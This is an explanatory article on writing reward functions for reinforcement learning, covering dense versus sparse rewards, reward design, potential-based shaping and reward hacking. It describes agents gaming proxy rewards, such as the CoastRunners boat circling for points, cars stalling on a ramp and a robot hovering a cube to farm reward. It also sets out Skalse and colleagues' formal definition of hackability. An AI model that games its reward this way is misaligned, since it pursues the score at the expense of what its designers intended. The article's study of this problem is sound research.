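# Reward functions written by language models, and the difficulty of specifying rewards for open-ended tasks

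## What a reward function is and why someone must write it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. The reward function is the rule or program that computes this number, and it supplies nearly all the information the training procedure has about the task. For example, an algorithm that teaches a simulated arm to push a cube will teach it to lift the cube instead if someone changes the reward function.

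Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, notes that most research takes a meaningful reward signal for granted, and that this signal most often comes from a function that a person programmed. Chess and Atari games come with a result or a score, but a task like cooking does not. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward has to be computed from its sensor readings, and there is no obvious function for doing so. The learning algorithm doesn't supply one either. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, pointed out that the theory requires only that rewards be limited in size, whatever their source. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had a language model draft reward code and revise it using training results, but the model still faces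 the human programmer's problem of deciding what the code should reward.

### States, actions and return

Suppose a robot arm must lift a cube off a table to a target height of 20 centimetres and hold it there for two seconds, making one decision every half second. The state consists of the positions of the arm, the gripper and the cube, and a timer that counts the consecutive half-seconds the cube has spent at the target height. The actions are motor commands. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives a probability to every action in each state. One recorded run of a policy is called a rollout, or trajectory.

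Researchers write this set-up as a Markov decision process. In the notation of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, the process and the quantity that training tries to maximise are

$$M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma, \rho_0), \qquad J(\pi; R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $P$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, $\rho_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, and $R$ is the reward function. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes earlier rewards count for more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that comes one step later is worth nine tenths as much. The sum is the discounted return of one rollout, and $J$ is its average over the rollouts that the policy $\pi$ produces.

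"Markov" means the current state contains everything from the past that matters for what comes next. This is why the timer has to be part of the state. Without it, a snapshot of the cube half a second into the hold would look the same as one two seconds in, and a reward function based only on snapshots would have to give them the same number.

The reward function $R$ determines which behaviour would be best. Real training often stops well short of that behaviour, and where it stops depends on the learner. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward can perform very differently after a change in the training algorithm's settings. Liu and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that the choice of reward function "entirely determines" the learned behaviour, on the grounds that $R$ is the only task-specific part of the objective.

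### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for the cube pays once, on success. Writing $k$ for the timer,

$$R_{\text{sparse}} = 1 \text{ if } k = 4, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A reward like this, which pays only on success, is sparse. A dense reward also pays for partial progress, usually as a sum of components, each with a weight that sets how much it counts. Let $d$ be the distance from gripper to cube in centimetres (40 at the start) and $h$ the height of the cube, up to 20. One possible dense reward has three components, for reaching, lifting and holding, with weights 1, 2 and 4:

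$$R_{\text{dense}} = 1\cdot\Big(1-\frac{d}{40}\Big) + 2\cdot\frac{h}{20} + 4\cdot\frac{k}{4}.$$

A successful rollout of seven steps might go as follows, with the weights already multiplied in.

| Step | What happens | Reach | Lift | Hold | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gripper halfway to the cube | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | Gripper closes on the cube | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
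| 2 | Cube at 10 cm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Cube at 20 cm, first half-second | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | Second half-second | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Third half-second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | Fourth half-second, task complete | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

The dense rewards add up to 25.5, or about 16.5 after discounting at 0.9. The sparse rewards add up to 1, or 0.53 after discounting.

If the robot drops the cube at step 4 and starts over, the dense total falls to 11 and the sparse total to 0. An arm that never moves gets 0 from both, so only the dense reward distinguishes a near miss from doing nothing. This matters most at the start of training, when the policy acts more or less at random and will almost never complete a two-second hold by luck. Nearly all early rollouts therefore score zero under the sparse reward, which gives the algorithm almost no differences in reward to learn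 from.

Each term added to make a reward denser is a guess about how the task should go. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward writing, describes the choice of density as a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with the designer's intent, and rewards that are well aligned but hard to optimise. In practice, rewards can fall between the two. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) compares a "sparse" and a "dense" reward for a robot that lifts a block 4 centimetres, and even the sparse one gives 1 for touching the block and 1.25 for grasping it, before the 2.25 for lifting it.

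Real dense rewards are longer than the toy version. *FOCUS* (2026), a method for training robots to act from camera images, comes with a hand-written reward for lifting a cube and bringing it to a goal position. It gives a weight of 10 to closeness between gripper and cube, 8 to grasping, 15 to clearing a height of 4 centimetres and 5 to a smoother measure of the same lift. Two more terms, with weights of 16 and 10, reward closeness to the goal. The reward also has more than a dozen other constants, such as the distance at which the gripper counts as near. No term specifically rewards holding the cube at the goal, but because the goal terms apply at every step, a policy that brings the cube there and stays gets the most reward.

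### The reward design problem

If a dense reward is only a means of getting the robot to succeed, the designer needs some other standard for telling a good reward from a bad one. Singh and colleagues supplied it by separating the reward, which the agent learns to maximise, from a fitness function $F$, by which the designer judges the result. For the cube, $F$ could be the share of test runs that end in a full two-second hold: eight holds in ten runs give $F = 0.8$. The reward design problem is then to find

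$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\text{Learn}_M(R))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions and $\text{Learn}_M(R)$ is the policy that a given learning algorithm arrives at in environment $M$ when it trains on $R$. The expectation is there because training involves chance. In the 2009 definition, $F$ scores the agent's whole life, including the clumsy early part; Ma and colleagues, like most later work on generated rewards, score the trained policy.

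An agent can succeed more often when its reward function $R$ differs from the fitness function $F$, which measures success. Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent's attempts to eat failed. The researchers trained agents under 3,240 different reward functions and compared the fitness that each produced. The best one penalised thirst. When the agent was hungry, being thirsty as well reduced its reward by an extra 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one had some penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive kept the agent drinking when it should have been eating.

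In a second experiment, from *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, the agent searched three corridors for a worm that moved to a new place each time the agent ate it. The agent could not see the worm from a distance, and it planned as though its current observation were complete. With eating as the only reward, it got stuck and ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward the search found, the agent ate 408.7, and most of that reward's weight was on a bonus for actions the agent had not tried recently.

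Singh and colleagues explain that the reward makes up for the learner's limits. An agent with unlimited time, an unchanging world, an algorithm sure to converge and an adequate view of the state could train on fitness alone and end up with the fittest policy. Agents with short lives or poor models need other guidance. A reward is therefore good for a particular learner in a particular environment, and may stop being good when either changes. The definition guarantees that the best candidate reward does no worse than the fitness-based reward, as long as the fitness-based reward is among the candidates.

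For the cube, the reach and lift terms have the same role as the water. Neither appears in $F$, but without them the robot might never get far enough for $F$ to measure anything. The code for *FOCUS* shows this separation, since its reward contains six working terms and a success measure whose weight of $10^{-16}$ is far too small to affect training.

### The intended goal, the fitness function and the reward

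The reward design problem treats $F$ as given, but somebody wrote $F$ too, as a stand-in for the intended goal. The intended goal is the behaviour the designer wants, whether or not anyone has put it into words or code. So the cube project can go wrong in two places.

The fitness function can miss the goal. A check on the cube's height passes a hold in which the arm jerks violently for the full two seconds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives such a hold as its example of a run that succeeds at the task but earns only 2 out of 5 for naturalness. The check would also pass a cube that the robot had wedged against its own forearm. The designer can also leave out part of the goal earlier, when first describing the task. The same study's sample instruction for its cube task is to lift the cube and hold it at the green marker, but it omits the two seconds that the stated objective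 requires.

The reward function can favour behaviour that the fitness function scores as failure. Suppose a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, and otherwise lasts ten seconds. Under the dense reward above, a robot that lifts the cube to 19 centimetres and keeps it there earns 2.9 on every remaining step. Its fitness is zero, but its total reward is 52.8, about twice the successful rollout's 25.5, and still higher after discounting (20.6 against 16.5). Each component looked sensible, but together they give the robot more reward for not finishing. A large enough completion bonus would fix this case, if the designer noticed it. Earning high reward while failing at the goal is called reward hacking.

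*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a language model wrote the reward for a simulated arm that had to lift a cube by 20 centimetres. The first version gave 0.5 for each step with the cube in the grip and 1 for each step with the cube at goal height. After training, the policy averaged 77 in grasp reward per 200-step run and never completed the lift. The lifting reward was larger than the grasp reward, but the policy received none of it until the cube reached goal height, so one component of a dense reward was itself sparse. The model then made the lifting reward proportional to height and doubled its weight, but it also quadrupled the penalty for distance between gripper and cube. Under the new version, a successful rollout scored lower per step (−1.64) than a failed one (−0.17).

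A mismatch between the reward and the fitness function $F$ is easier to find than one between $F$ and the goal. The first shows up as a low success rate when someone tests the policy. Finding the second requires watching the robot, because the score is $F$ itself. Ma and colleagues call $F$ the ground-truth reward, which is reasonable inside a benchmark, where methods are ranked by their scores. Outside a benchmark, $F$ may itself be a proxy, a measure that matches the goal only imperfectly.

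### Open-ended tasks

The cube is an easy case because most people would accept "at 20 centimetres for two seconds" as a fair test. A task is open-ended when people can recognise success but cannot easily write a formula for it.

Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, in which people watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. They thought it was unclear how anyone would write a reward for the same behaviour by hand. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) includes a hand-coded backflip reward as a baseline, and training on it worked. However, a high score from such a formula does not guarantee that the backflip looks good to a person watching. More elaborate flips are also technically harder to reward. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), a simulated one-legged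 robot had to turn over twice in a single jump, and an agent whose reward depended only on the present moment failed to learn it. The reward has to track how many rotations the robot has completed, much as the cube reward has to track time.

Good sportsmanship in racing is harder to specify than speed. Lap time measures speed exactly, but it is a sparse reward. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Fuchs, Song and colleagues replaced it during training with progress along the course, and their agent beat the fastest of more than 50,000 human players of the racing simulator. Rules of conduct require more terms. The reward in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) has eight weighted components, including progress along the track and a penalty for cutting corners.

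But no list of penalties obviously defines fairness. A large penalty for touching another car may teach the agent to give way at every corner, while a small one may teach it to shove. Human stewards consider who was entitled to the space and who could have avoided the collision, and they do not always agree. The format of the code can also limit what the reward takes into account. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) prompts a language model to split the racing reward into separate functions, each of which receives the current observation, the previous one and the course. A function that scores the fairness of an overtaking move would therefore have to rely on two consecutive observations, unless the observations themselves include some history.

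"Open-ended" also describes a stream of tasks that nobody has fixed in advance. Each task may be as simple as the cube task, but no one can write its reward beforehand without knowing what the task will be. Mathewson concludes that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if someone must first define a reward function for every new environment.

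## Writing a reward by hand

People usually design rewards for tasks like the cube lift by trial and error. Researchers using established benchmarks can skip this step, but in real-life applications, the choice of reward is a major factor in success, according to Roy (2024) in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### Trial and error

The designer picks the state variables that the reward will use, writes a component for each thing that seems to matter, and guesses the weights. The designer then trains an agent, watches what it does and changes the reward. For *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) asked research teams how they had designed their published driving rewards. All 8 teams that described their process had written a weighted sum, then adjusted its weights or components until the agent learned to drive well enough.

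Even an obvious reward component can measure the wrong thing. In the 2021 preprint of the same article, Knox and colleagues tried rewarding a car for the fraction of the route it completes. A car that always stops halfway earns the same average reward as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off, even though the researchers would much rather have a ride cancelled than be dropped halfway to work.

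Choosing weights is harder still, because the components come in different units. A driving reward might have to weigh a speeding fine against hours lost in court or a passenger's fright when the car brakes late. Knox and colleagues suspect that people tune weights by trial and error partly because they have no principled way to convert between units. One option is to price everything in money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for small risks of death, using a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020, but Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a driving agent on such a reward.

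The cube task shows how fixing one flaw in a reward can create another. Under the dense reward from the previous section, with a discount factor of 0.9, hovering at 19 centimetres earns 20.6 and a finished lift only 16.5. If the designer adds a completion bonus of 10, it arrives at step 6 and is discounted to 5.3, which raises the finished lift to 21.8, above the hover. But the robot can earn more by holding the cube at 20 centimetres for a second and a half, dipping it by a centimetre to reset the timer, and starting again. Each two-second cycle gives rewards of 4, 5, 6 and 2.9, and a ten-second run earns 30.3. The designer will probably discover this only after training another agent.

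Each round therefore requires at least one training run, plus the time to watch the result. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports training times for a version of Singh and colleagues' small food-and-water grid. With algorithms based on neural networks, one agent took between 3 and 11 minutes to train. Training results depend partly on chance, so the researchers averaged over ten agents per reward. Testing a single reward this way would take between half an hour and nearly two hours if the agents were trained one after another.

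Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners, of whom 22 (92%) had used trial and error on their most recent reward. Eighteen had judged the reward by watching the trained agent, and 15 had plotted some measure of performance. Seven had caught the agent exploiting a loophole and had changed the reward to close it. Ma and colleagues cite this survey for the 92% and for the claim that 89% of respondents considered their rewards suboptimal, but the 89% does not appear in the survey results. The closest result is that 4 of the 24 said they had not seen suboptimal behaviour after training, which leaves at most 83% who had. With so few respondents, neither percentage is precise.

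### Rewards that fit only one learner

If a designer tunes a reward until one agent learns well, the reward may work only for that agent. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, and they tested for it in the food-and-water grid. The score is again the number of steps without hunger, this time in runs of 200 steps. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

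The researchers took 5,196 of these rewards and trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each state. They ranked the rewards by the agents' scores, changed one setting of the algorithm, and ranked them again. The rankings barely agreed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.11 after a change in the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the estimates, and between 0.04 and 0.12 after changes in the discount factor.

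These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Ten agents per reward is a small sample, and noise alone pushes the correlation towards zero. Changing the discount factor can also change which behaviour is best under a given reward, so it alters the task as well as the learner. Still, the biggest gaps remained when the researchers trained 1,000 more agents. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it scored about 94,000 on average with a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 with 0.99.

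Switching to a different algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues used 107 handwritten rewards to compare Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN). The correlations between rankings ran from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In a rerun with 30 agents each, the gap narrowed to about 139,000 against 15,000.

The hand-written reward functions came from a study of 30 people with training or experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the food-and-water task. On average they tried 4.1 different reward functions. All the available algorithms could learn the task from a reward given only for not being hungry, but 97% of the participants added shaping terms, which are extra rewards intended to guide the learner.

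Of the 22 participants whose rewards the researchers could check for overfitting, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that with at least one of three standard algorithms, the reward they submitted did clearly worse than another they had tried. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted one that scored 1,031. This test is loose because a bad result with any one algorithm counts. When Booth and colleagues instead compared average scores across the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted.

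Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) made a more basic mistake by writing a reward under which even the best possible policy failed at the task in some layouts. The researchers computed these policies directly, so the failures came from the reward, not from the learning. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were correct when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were correct when they were in opposite corners.

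Most participants (83%) set the numbers by judging how good each state was. One of them gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking is sensible, but an agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, so the best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever, receiving 0.3 per step while hungry. Only 30% of participants talked about how rewards accumulate. One who did warned against rewarding a hungry agent for not being thirsty, since it would stay at the water. Yet the reward function the study lists for this participant gives 0.5 for that state, and it fails when food and water are far apart.

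The percentages come from an hour spent on a toy problem and might be different in a professional project. But the participants had only four numbers to set and an exact definition of success, and real projects often have neither advantage.

Overfitting also affects comparisons between hand-written and generated rewards. Ma and colleagues point out that the algorithm settings in their benchmarks were tuned to make the human-written rewards work well. A generated reward that does badly with those settings might do better with others.

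### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues looked for faults in reward functions without training an agent. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and worked out the full reward for 10 of them, usually with help from the papers' authors. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five indicates a flaw, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

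| Check | What counts as failing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did; none of the 8 examined closely gave a guarantee |
| Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse earns more | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | Driving beats staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 failed |
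| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents misbehave in a way that the reward pays for | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 failed |
| Redundant attributes | Two components count the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers tuned the reward to get better learning | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
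| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the ending conditions or the length of a time step | 9 of 10 failed |

Some of these results depend on judgement. Knox and colleagues identified missing attributes using their own list of what matters in driving, which includes fuel, wear on the vehicle, obeying the law and the passengers' experience. Identifying shaping also takes some interpretation, though many cases are clear. One reward penalises every lane change, which discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. The subtle loophole comes from a racing game whose reward penalises distance from the centre of the track, so the cars stay in the middle instead of taking the best line.

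Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes, and they suggest this is because designers would have noticed them during trial-and-error tuning and changed the reward. They also consider tuning appropriate when it affects only a separate shaping term, or when watching an agent changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

For the preference check, the researchers compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half the route and then crashes. They assumed that everyone involved would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards they could calculate give the crash a higher total. For example, one reward used with the driving simulator CARLA adds 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage, so a car that crashes after 500 metres finishes about 500 points ahead of one that never moved. *Towards Improving Reward Design in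 RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed a numerical measure of alignment for reward designers.

The risk check asks how often a car could crash before it would do better, by its reward, to stay parked. Let $G$ be the total reward of a trip and $p$ the share of trips that succeed. Driving and parking break even when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

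In the paper's example, the reward is 10 for a successful trip, −5 for staying parked and −10 for a crash. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when $p$, the probability of a successful trip, is 0.25, or one success for every three crashes. If a full trip is 1 kilometre and crashes happen halfway, those four trips cover 2.5 kilometres, or about 0.83 kilometres per crash. If the car averages more than that between crashes, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked.

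For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far US drivers aged 16 and 17 travel per collision when they are legally drunk. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drivers would score higher by driving than by staying parked. This reward subtracts $1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$ points for a collision at $v$ metres per second, so a car loses 4,500 points for a crash at walking pace, say 2 metres per second. But it also subtracts 0.1 points for every tenth of a second until the car arrives, so a parked car keeps losing points too.

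The comparison has limits. One of the nine rewards was written for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. A more serious objection is that a realistic crash penalty might teach an inexperienced agent never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start from a policy that already drives passably, or start with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. They tested neither idea, and they leave training an agent on a reward that passes the checks to future work.

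### Potential-based shaping

Both Knox and colleagues and Booth and colleagues advise designers to keep the reward that defines the task separate from the terms that help the agent learn it. This leaves the problem of choosing helpful terms that do not change the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved it for one family of terms. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher the closer the state seems to success. On moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$, the agent receives the base reward $R$ plus the discounted change in potential:

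$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted extra terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of each state in between appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms carry the same discount, so they cancel, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. In an endless run with $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded potentials, the last term, $\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)$, goes to zero. In runs that end, the designer can remove it by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

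Suppose a wheeled robot has to reach a charger 4 metres away, moving one metre per step along the lines of a grid. The base reward is 1 on arrival, which ends the run, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. To speed up learning, the designer adds 1 point for every metre the robot gets closer, and subtracts nothing when it moves away. The robot can then drive around a one-metre square whose corners are 4, 3, 2 and 3 metres from the charger. Each lap has two steps towards the charger and two steps away, so the robot gets 2 points per lap before discounting, and it can repeat the lap forever.

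In the potential-based version, $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the charger. Without discounting, the extra reward for one lap would now be 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, because the robot loses on the way out what it gained on the way in. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the four extra terms are 1.3, 1.2, −0.7 and −0.6, which do not quite cancel within a lap. Circling still brings no advantage, because the discounted extra terms add up to 4 whatever the robot does.

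| Behaviour | Base reward only | With pay for getting closer | With potential-based terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the charger | 0.73 | 4.17 | 4.73 |
| Circles forever | 0 | 5.52 | 4.00 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

The theorem holds for any potential. Every policy that is optimal with the extra terms is optimal without them, and vice versa. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem in this form and uses potentials that come from a language model. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of added term may make a worse policy optimal. The only exceptions are rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor and adding a constant to it. They also showed that some well-known failures of shaping came from terms without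 the potential-based form.

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a learner like Q-learning, adding the terms has the same effect as raising its initial estimates by $\Phi(s)$. The potential works like the designer's first guess at how good each state is. A good guess saves the agent a lot of exploring. If the guess is bad, the agent has to unlearn it, and may not have enough training time to do so.

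For the cube, the designer could use the sparse reward as $R$ and the old dense sum of reaching, lifting and holding as the potential $\Phi$, which is set to zero when a run ends. Hovering at 19 centimetres and dipping to reset the timer would then earn no more than doing nothing. The finished lift from the earlier example would earn 0.53 more than either, which is the discounted value of the sparse reward.

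Driving researchers rarely use this method. Knox and colleagues looked closely at 8 papers with shaped rewards, and none separated the shaping from the underlying reward or discussed a guarantee of this kind. The method is difficult to use partly because it requires an underlying reward, and there is no agreed one for driving.

Adding potential-based terms does not correct a wrong base reward, because the theorem preserves that reward's best policy. If a designer added such terms to the CARLA reward, the totals for the parked car and the crashing car would shift by the same amount, because both start from the same state. The crash would still score about 500 points more. Likewise, a potential that favours smooth movement might help the robot find a smooth hold of the cube sooner, but with the sparse reward as the base, an equally fast jerky hold would still earn as much.

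## How a proxy reward diverges from the goal

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

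The score is a reasonable guide to progress when a player is trying to race, because a boat that gets further passes more targets. It is misleading only when the player gives up racing, and the researchers had not considered that possibility until training produced a player that did so.

DeepMind (2020) describes the target points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. The wheeled robot in the previous section circled its charger for the same reason. To fix the boat's behavior, the designers would have needed to make the target points potential-based and also add a base reward for finishing the race.

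The general pattern, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens when a learned evaluator scores a language model. Early in training, high scores go with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from, where its scores are a much weaker sign of quality. A hand-written reward has a similar weakness. Ranking the behaviours its designer had in mind correctly is little evidence that it will rank others correctly, and training searches among those others too.

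### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Let $J_{\text{true}}$ be a policy's average return under the true reward, which captures the intended goal exactly, and $J_{\text{proxy}}$ its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

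$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give equal returns to two policies that differ in true return. The definition does not depend on whether training would ever make the bad change. Skalse and colleagues chose it partly because nobody can reliably predict which policies a learning algorithm will pass through.

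"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only a clean attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward is lower. If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, meaning that a higher proxy reward never comes with a lower true reward, provided the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. If the robot can act at random, this proxy becomes hackable too.

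| Policy | Proxy return (attic and bedroom) | True return (all three rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the attic and the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Cleans the attic and the bedroom | 2 | 2 |
| Cleans the attic, and tosses a coin to decide on the bedroom | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the robot cleans the bedroom instead of the kitchen, the proxy return rises and the true return stays the same, which the definition allows. If the robot gives up cleaning the kitchen for a 50% chance of cleaning the bedroom, the proxy return rises by 0.5 and the true return falls by 0.5. This second trade is impossible if the robot can't randomize which rooms it cleans.

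Skalse and colleagues prove that for nearly any proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. A useful proxy must therefore rank all policies as the true reward does. Potential-based shaping meets this standard because it shifts all returns by the same amount.

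The result is so restrictive because return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the number of times the policy can expect to take action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Each policy is then a point in space whose coordinates are these visit counts, and each reward function picks out the direction in which return rises fastest. When two rewards point in different directions, some small step goes up according to one and down according to the other. Stochastic policies fill a solid region of this space, so there is room to take that step. Deterministic policies are isolated points, and the step may land where there is no policy.

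The theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose proxy return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result, which fails when all the policies' visit counts lie on a single line. The designer's own proxy may still be hackable. For example, the attic-only reward is hackable even without any randomness.

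Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing reward as hackable if the robot could do more good by solving climate change, although no robot is likely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the condition too restrictive. It argues that a definition of reward hacking should specify what counts as a reasonable proxy and how low the true reward has to fall. Hackability is a property of a pair of rewards, and Skalse and colleagues write that it is "far from a guarantee" of reward hacking during training.

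### Capability and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested how often a proxy reward diverges from the goal, and whether this happens more with more capable agents. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. Some proxies had the right components with the wrong weights. Others used different measures for the same goal, or measured only part of the area that mattered. They varied capability mainly by increasing the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

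| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | Did not drop |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weights | Dropped suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Measures | Dropped suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Area | Dropped suddenly |
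| COVID | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Weights | Did not drop |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Measures | Dropped suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | Did not drop |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of game score | Measures | Did not drop |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Measures | Dropped gradually |

In the traffic task with average speed as the proxy, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to make room, but it made the average commute much longer, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a shift in behavior a phase transition. A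 designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of it.

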